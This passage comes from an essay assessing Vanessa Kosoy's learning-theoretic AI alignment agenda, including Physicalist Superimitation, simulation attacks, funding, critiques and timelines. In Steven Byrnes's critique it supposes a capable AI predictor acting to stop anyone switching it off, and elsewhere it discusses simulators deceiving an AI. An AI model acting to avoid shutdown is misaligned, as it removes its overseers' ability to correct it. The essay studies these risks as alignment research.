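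Her proposed defence is the *Physicalist Agreement Conjecture*, which says that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. A physicalist hypothesis describes a universe without starting from anyone's observations, so both agents give the simulators' universe about the same weight. To fool an AI that observes its user closely, the simulators must also simulate the user. A physicalist agent expects to find itself wherever its program runs, so the user should expect to be in that simulation too. The AI and the user should therefore give the simulation similar credence.

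Under the conjecture, nobody can deceive the AI without equally deceiving the user. Both could still accept the simulation, and the AI would then still meet Criterion A, which measures it against the user's beliefs.

This conjecture is not yet fully formal. Infra-Bayesian physicalism has no general rule for updating beliefs, so Kosoy can describe the agents' final beliefs only loosely, in terms of how they behave. In 2022 she also wondered whether the agents would need similar utility functions. That could make the argument circular, because the AI relies on agreement to identify the right user and gets its utility function from the user it identifies. The condition about evidence is also awkward, because a superhuman AI will soon know many things that its user doesn't. A useful theorem would have to compare the AI's beliefs with those the user would hold given the same evidence.

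### Cheap simulations and imperfect search

The simulators might save effort by simulating the user only roughly. The AI might not notice, but the real user wouldn't regard this crude copy as herself, so she would have no reason to expect to be in the simulation. Kosoy doubts that a crude copy would fool the AI, because the AI must be unable to distinguish it from a real person. If one would, she suggests extending the agent detector to also accept rough simulations.

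That extension lets the AI recognise the crude copy as its user, and if the copy is faithful enough, the AI infers roughly the right goals. But the real user still doesn't believe in the simulation, so the AI may pursue her goals in a world she thinks is imaginary.

A related worry is that the simulators could change who counts as the user. Kosoy replied to a reader that a convincing simulation has to reproduce the back-and-forth between the user and the AI. The simulators therefore can't weaken that interaction much without revealing the simulation, and a slight delay would leave the user within the threshold for counting as the user. This argument works for detailed simulations, but a crude copy of the user might not register as an agent at all, and the simulators could then try to put an agent of their own in its place.

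Readers of the 2022 proposal also objected that a hostile process could develop within the AI's search for hypotheses, rather than as a hypothesis itself. No practical AI can examine every hypothesis, so it has to use shortcuts to find good ones, and a hostile process could steer the search towards hypotheses that suit its own ends. Kosoy answered that the AI will run an algorithm with a proof, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that it converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability, as is already the case for small MDPs. That would meet the objection, but it makes PSI's safety depend on an efficient learner for a frugal universal prior, which the agenda doesn't have.

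### Is the user a physicalist?

The agreement argument compares two physicalist agents, and the user may not be one. Kosoy considers three possibilities.

| User | AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalist | Physicalist | Human values would have to obey the monotonicity principle |
| Cartesian | Treats the user's viewpoint as privileged | Only an early sketch exists |
| Cartesian | Physicalist | The AI must translate the user's goals and may ignore computations she wants to prevent |

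In the last case, the AI would not be fully aligned by Kosoy's criterion, though she again suggests the difference might be small in practice. In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she called monotonicity by far the biggest problem with infra-Bayesian physicalism, and therefore with PSI. The non-monotonic version of the framework removes that constraint, but it does not show that human beliefs work as the agreement conjecture requires.

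Even a physicalist user could start from a different prior than the AI's. Kosoy expects the difference to resemble a change of universal computer, ideally one that takes few bits to describe. This difference would eventually stop mattering if the agents can learn from their mistakes. But if there are traps, the AI might make an irreversible choice before its beliefs and the user's converge. Kosoy hopes this isn't critical, but acknowledges that PSI may have to make more use of the user's inferred beliefs.

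### Four stages

Kosoy's plan is to first find fairly good solutions to the agenda's five foundational problems, while developing PSI from an informal model into a working system.

- The *informal model* draws on mathematical ideas but isn't rigorous. It gains detail until researchers can formalise at least part of it.
- A *toy model* would be rigorous but rest on completely unrealistic assumptions. Researchers would prove things about it, including whether it is aligned, and then relax the assumptions. They might first ignore computing time altogether, then let it grow with the number of states in a hypothesis, and finally require it to grow only as a power of the length of the hypothesis's description.
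- A *semi-realistic model* would be one that people could conceivably build in a utopian scenario, for example if all research on AI capabilities stopped and they had 100 years to get the system started.
- An *implementation* might be anything from code with formally verified guarantees to an algorithm only loosely based on the model. In the looser case, its builders would use the theory to argue that the differences don't matter. It might or might not resemble deep learning.

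Researchers would also need answers from outside computer science before building it, such as facts about human brains that the design or the guarantee takes as inputs. The finished system might be less capable than an unsafe rival. Kosoy says that precautions against traps and against harmful side effects of computations could reduce its capability, as could the unusual form of the AI's goals.

In 2023 she placed PSI at the informal stage and said that work on it should be at best a second priority until the foundations were much more advanced.

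PSI does not appear to have left that stage since then. Repairing the monotonicity principle removed an obstacle, but it changed the underlying framework rather than specifying the protocol. The 2025 papers that Kosoy announced on LessWrong concern regret bounds and ambiguous online learning. In the funding proposal for her group, Kosoy calls PSI "one candidate approach" to a provable protocol. All three of the group's main research areas are foundational.

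More recently Kosoy has discussed *computational superimitation* (COSI), apparently a newer name for the same idea. A critic worried that she and Appel might decide on their own that they had specified alignment correctly and build a superintelligence on that basis. Kosoy replied that she hopes people will build one based on COSI or a successor, but only once the theory is far more developed and researchers have extensively validated its assumptions.

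A toy model can be studied without the full physicalist framework. Kosoy recommends starting with superimitation in the Cartesian setting, where an AI is given another agent's policy and has to pursue that agent's goals better than the agent does. This setting leaves out the problems of detecting agents, identifying the user and countering the simulation attack. Even in this simpler setting, nobody has yet proved that an AI can do this for an imperfect agent.

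## How does the agenda grade itself, and do others agree?

Kosoy has assessed her own progress several times. About a year after the 2021 article on infra-Bayesian physicalism, she reported little progress on its open problems, because she had spent most of that year on regret bounds for bandits, but she also hadn't found any new flaws. She thought the strongest objection to the framework was the conflict between its monotonicity principle and human preferences, and every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. The framework was still her best guess about what all sufficiently advanced minds eventually become. She also called PreDCA, the first version of Physicalist Superimitation (PSI), the most promising direction she knew for solving alignment.

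In the April 2023 article she was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would arrive in time. She judged progress pretty good for the hours people had put in, though most of the work was still ahead, and said that no obstacle had cast doubt on the entire endeavour.

The remark about obstacles applies to the programme as a whole, since parts of it have failed. Readers refuted the uniqueness conjecture in the comments on that same article, and Kosoy already knew about the monotonicity problem. That problem was later repaired, which gives some support to her habit of continuing when one part fails. But several of the programme's 18 research directions could fail without the programme seeming to be in trouble, so the absence of a fatal obstacle is only modest evidence that it will succeed.

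In late 2024 or early 2025, Kosoy reviewed the 2023 article for LessWrong's annual vote on which older posts have held up. She listed new publications and several parallel lines of research, and said the agenda still had more problems ready to work on than researchers, so the number of competent researchers was still the bottleneck. The undated funding proposal for CORAL, her research group, was online by March 2026 and was for hiring a third researcher. Kosoy does not appear to have published a fuller assessment since then.

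Her diagnosis has hardly changed over these years, but she now sees the protocol as one candidate among others, having once called it the most promising direction for alignment. The case for the agenda now depends more on the foundations.

### Plans and results

Some of Kosoy's plans had a rough date or were described specifically enough to check. The list of posts on Kosoy's profile, as of May 2026, shows what became of several of them.

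| Plan | When stated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A prize and a fast track into alignment research at ALTER | September 2022 | Closed, with no post announcing a winner |
| A paper on imprecise bandits | April 2023 | Out in May 2024 |
| Work on how learners discover which features of the world matter | December 2023 | No post announcing a paper |
| An account of quantum mechanics, by Szűcs | December 2023 | Published |
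| A second training track for new researchers | December 2023 | Further mentoring calls in 2025 and 2026 |

ALTER is the Israeli nonprofit where Kosoy directs AI research. The missing announcement doesn't mean nobody won the prize, since the organisers may have told entrants directly or published the result elsewhere.

Appel was also working on a textbook about infra-Bayesianism. Several readers of the 2021 article had asked for a gentler explanation, and one worried that its writers' explanations kept overshooting their audience. The book does not appear to have come out, but Kosoy released a series of video lectures on the agenda in October 2024.

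The record for papers is fairly good, though they tend to be late. In a December 2023 interview with Petillo, Kosoy hoped to publish the bandit paper "very soon", and it came out five months later. Her next two papers, on robust decisions and ambiguous online learning, followed in April and June 2025. Neither is the work on features that she had said would come next. Such delays and changes of plan are normal in mathematics, where nobody can predict how long a proof will take, but they make it hard to tell when any particular gap in the agenda will close.

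### People and money

In 2023 Kosoy planned to put considerable effort into bringing in more researchers, which she hoped would speed up progress by a significant factor. In spring 2022 she had already advertised for a mathematician and for someone to help explain infra-Bayesianism. She then ran a track at MATS, a research training programme, and in February 2025 asked who would be interested in a mentorship programme of her own. Another call for people to work with her went out in January 2026 through PIBBSS, a research fellowship. All of these calls have closed.

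They did produce research. Hanna Gabor's work on haggling, for example, came out of MATS. In a comment on her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, Kosoy says she continues to use the list with the people she mentors at MATS. But when she wrote the funding proposal, CORAL's team was still only her and Appel. An internship programme in Israel, which she described to Petillo as a fantasy, was on hold because of the war. The effort has so far brought in temporary collaborators rather than permanent staff, and they may take much of what they learn with them when they go.

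Kosoy reports that the group spent about $400,000 in the year before the proposal. The money came from

- the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder
- a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- the Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI, which both paid Kosoy directly rather than the group.

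MIRI's support is notable because, as Kosoy told Petillo, the institute has turned to public outreach and policy, believing there is no time left to develop this sort of theory.

The proposal was for about a year of funding to cover a third researcher's salary, employment costs, overhead and conference travel. It appeared on Manifund, a website where donors can fund individual projects, but raised nothing and received no comments. This is weak evidence about how experts rate the agenda, because donors may never have read the proposal or may have thought that CORAL's existing funders would pay. It does show a shortage of money as well as people, since Kosoy wanted to hire and had not raised the money there.

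She said the project could fail if she didn't find a suitable researcher, if the researcher wasn't skilled enough, or if the chosen line of research was largely unsuccessful. These are sensible answers for a one-year hire, but they leave out two risks to the whole agenda: the theory could arrive too late, and it could describe AI systems nobody builds.

### Who reads the mathematics?

The 2021 article on physicalism has 23 comments on LessWrong, but the two posts that contain its proofs have none. One reader with a strong interest in the subject said the article left him very confused because it was a wall of mathematics for which he had no intuition. Another thought he would need a year to become familiar with the notation. A question Kosoy once asked about skincare products drew 48 comments, while her June 2025 announcement of *Ambiguous Online Learning* drew two.

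There is little public sign that anyone outside the group has worked through the results that exist only as forum posts. Readers may have checked the proofs without commenting, though, and people have found errors elsewhere in the agenda, as David Jaz Myers did in one version of string machines. The recent papers are in a better position. *Ambiguous Online Learning* has appeared in the proceedings of the Conference on Learning Theory, where other specialists review submissions. Kosoy is also now a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Haifa, where she does the same research as she does for CORAL. Academic review can establish that a theorem is correct and interesting to learning theorists, but it doesn't test whether the theorem helps with alignment.

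*Theory*, part of a 2025 survey of technical AI safety known as the shallow review, describes the agenda as an attempt to create a theory of agents that covers both humans and the AIs people want, and that specifies what it means for two agents to be aligned. The practical goal is to produce formal requirements for a training setup. The survey lists six papers for the agenda and between four and ten for each of the other eight theoretical approaches, so the agenda, with a core team of two, produced about as many papers as the others. The reviewers say that they are not specialists in most of what they cover and spent only about two hours on each entry, so their count reflects how active the agenda was rather than how good the work is.

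The wider field is also small. Agent Foundations 2026, a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University, was planned for about 35 people. AIXI Labs, a new organisation, also intends to start from Hutter's model, to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence is dangerous and to develop safeguards. These are signs that a few other researchers find the starting point useful, but they don't show that those researchers accept Kosoy's answers.

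The most favourable detailed review of the 2023 article came from Marcus Ogren, who disclosed that he is married to Kosoy. He also wrote the paper that repaired monotonicity. He thinks the main plan is what a competent civilisation would do, and that a non-negligible part of the agenda's expected benefit comes from the plan working more or less as intended. He considers smaller benefits far more likely, such as warning other researchers about problems they had missed or giving them parts of PSI to use in other designs. Before PSI, he had thought that Kosoy's work mostly solved odd problems in which an AI seemed stupid rather than misaligned. He now sees PSI mainly as a demonstration that fundamental questions about agents can lead to new ideas for alignment, and he expects better ones to follow.

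Another reader called the agenda very promising and wanted researchers to combine it with approaches such as *AI control*, which aims to get useful work safely from an AI even if it is misaligned. An earlier, long critical review of infra-Bayesianism had questioned how much the formalism had achieved.

### Does a regret bound hide the hard part?

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whose own work draws on the human brain, published a critique of Kosoy's approach in 2021 and included her replies. He said he had low confidence in his criticism and wanted her to continue, with more resources.

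He illustrated the approach with one of her proposals, *Hippocratic timeline-driven learning*. It aims for an AI that never makes things worse than if the user had worked alone, judged by the user's own beliefs. The AI and the user share one keyboard. The user regularly estimates their chances of succeeding or failing within the next hour, day or month without more help. The AI uses this to learn what the user tends to do and which of their actions they later feel good about.

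When the AI takes over, it draws a few plans at random from those the user might have followed and picks the most promising. This restrained form of optimisation is called *quantilization*. The AI doesn't search for the best possible plan because that plan might be one the user would never have tried and could lead to disaster. Suppose the user's own plans lead to disaster within the next hour at most 1% of the time. If the AI draws five, the chance that any is disastrous is at most 5%, so the plan it picks has at most a 5% chance of disaster. The AI takes over only when the expected benefit outweighs the added risk.

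Byrnes agreed that this would be safe if the AI's predictions were accurate enough, but he worried about building the predictor. If the user is about to write down a new idea, the AI has to come up with the same idea and work out its consequences to predict where it will lead. He argued that an AI can only do this if it treats finding good ideas as a goal and gets rewarded for useful thoughts, as people do. Such an AI might infer that it could learn more if nobody could switch it off, and act on that before it became a reliable predictor.

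He therefore expected that a regret bound for a very capable learner would have to deal explicitly with deception, off-switches and similar dangers. The proofs he had seen barely mentioned them. He couldn't point to a particular error, but he suspected the proofs skipped the hard part of the problem.

Kosoy answered with her comparison to cryptography, where a proof covers every attack that its assumptions allow without listing each one. She still uses the dangers Byrnes mentioned to check that her models haven't assumed a problem away. She agreed with him that a capable AI has to learn which thoughts to pursue, and said she was trying to formalise this with metacognitive agents.

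She also rejected his claim that she was studying one particular class of algorithms. In her view, any reasonable reinforcement learner must achieve vanishing Bayesian regret under some natural prior. She believes deep reinforcement learning achieves this too, although nobody can yet say how fast the regret shrinks.

Her cryptography argument is right about proofs that exist, but it doesn't show that anyone will find one for the kind of learner Byrnes had in mind. None appears to exist yet for metacognitive agents in a world with traps. Byrnes hadn't proved his position either. Since he wrote, developers have made AI systems much more capable by rewarding chains of reasoning that lead to correct answers. This fits his view that strong systems learn by pursuing useful thoughts, but it doesn't show whether a general proof could cover them.

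### 2028

The 2023 article ends with "See you all in 2028!", which a footnote describes as a hope. Eight months later, Kosoy told Petillo that expecting artificial general intelligence within ten years seemed a little extreme to her. She thought AI capable of threatening human existence was multiple decades away.

Others now expect major changes much sooner. OpenAI, in "Research acceleration" (September 2026), set itself the target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about software engineering (SWE) from the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a little below 30%. That is up from about 15%, though the post warns that these guesses are unstable. OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast, and Redwood's estimate still makes full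 automation by the end of 2028 unlikely. But a plan that needs decades would be a poor bet if it could help only by being completed.

By October 2026, about 70% of the time between Kosoy's article and OpenAI's target date had passed. The agenda still had no efficient learner for a frugal universal prior and no regret bound for a physicalist agent, and PSI was at the first of its four planned stages. At roughly this pace, the full plan would not be finished by 2028.

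Kosoy answers that theory matters however much time there is. If governments delay dangerous AI, the delay only provides time, and she thinks the most important use of that time is to build the theoretical foundations. This is a good argument if the delay lasts for decades, but it is much less persuasive if the delay is short or never comes, because a proof finished after the dangerous system is built doesn't protect anyone.

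For that case, partial results matter more than the complete plan. Kosoy described three ways in which the theory could affect real systems.

- Somebody might develop a theory of deep learning, or at least strong conjectures about it, which researchers could combine with the theory of agents to analyse existing systems.
- The agenda might lead to new algorithms that replace deep learning and come with guarantees.
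- Engineers might reason by analogy from a simple model that is provably aligned to a practical system that nobody can prove anything about.

The third way requires the least. It has a precedent in deep Q-learning, which uses neural networks to estimate the value of actions. Its designers modelled it on simple Q-learning, for which mathematicians do have a theory. But an analogy gives no guarantee, and it can fail where the two systems differ.

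### Could AI finish the work?

If AI automates research, it could also speed up the agenda. Two reviewers of the 2023 article drew opposite conclusions from this. One thought the agenda was underrated. He wrote that many people talk about armies of automated alignment researchers, but few think about what those researchers should do, and that solving Kosoy's problems might be one of their main tasks. The other liked the agenda but thought work on superintelligence in the AIXI setting was overrated as a way to reduce existential risk, compared with agendas that rely on automating research. Other readers asked him to elaborate and to name better agendas, but he doesn't appear to have replied.

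The two views are partly compatible, because someone could first work on making automated researchers safe enough to use and later give them Kosoy's problems. The views conflict over what a mathematician should do today, which depends on how much of the agenda AI could take over.

AI systems can already contribute to new mathematics. In 2026 a group of number theorists used GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, to generate the first proofs of several theorems. They started from these proofs, then wrote and reviewed the final versions themselves. No similar work on the agenda's open problems appears to be public.

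Some of those problems look suitable. Kosoy's conjecture that short random programs rarely produce agentic policies is stated exactly, so a computer could check a formal proof of it line by line, and people could accept the proof even from an AI they didn't trust. Proving it resembles the tasks on which Redwood Research expects the fastest progress, which are hard to do but easy to check and need few new ideas. Redwood expects that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on software tasks of this kind that would take people years or even decades.

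Much of the agenda, though, can't be checked by computer, including whether a prior is rich enough for the real world and whether a definition of agency matches what people mean by an agent. An AI could propose a hundred definitions and prove theorems about each, but someone would still have to judge which is right. If another AI does the judging, its judgement has to be trustworthy, and ensuring that is close to the problem the theory was supposed to solve. Automation would probably help most with the formal conjectures and least with the informal proposals, including PSI.

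### Theory before the systems exist

Kosoy accepts that she is writing a theory of systems that do not yet exist. She thinks this is necessary because trends measured on today's AI may not carry over to more powerful AI. She also argues that it is possible because algorithms are mathematical objects, which people can study before anyone runs them, whereas physicists can't get far without measurements. She still needs to know which properties of the real world to assume, and she thinks existing science may already provide enough of them.

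She compares the situation with climate change. Scientists can predict warming beyond anything people have experienced because they know the physics of carbon dioxide. With AI, she says, it is as if scientists had only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, and could argue forever about what it meant. She hopes a theory will settle the argument about AI, even if the answer is that everyone can relax.

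People who prefer experiments can draw a different lesson from the same comparison, because physicists tested in the laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat before they applied the result to a planet. Without comparable tests, a theory of agents could be consistent and still describe the wrong systems, as the critic of infra-Bayesianism feared.

Kosoy wants experiments too, but she told Petillo that alignment currently has too little theory for theory and experiments to guide each other. She acknowledged that her research has much less contact with experiments than singular learning theory does. She already had questions she wanted experiments to answer, and she planned in the long term to have a group work on them closely with her. She had not yet started that group, and the later funding proposal mentions only two people, both theorists.
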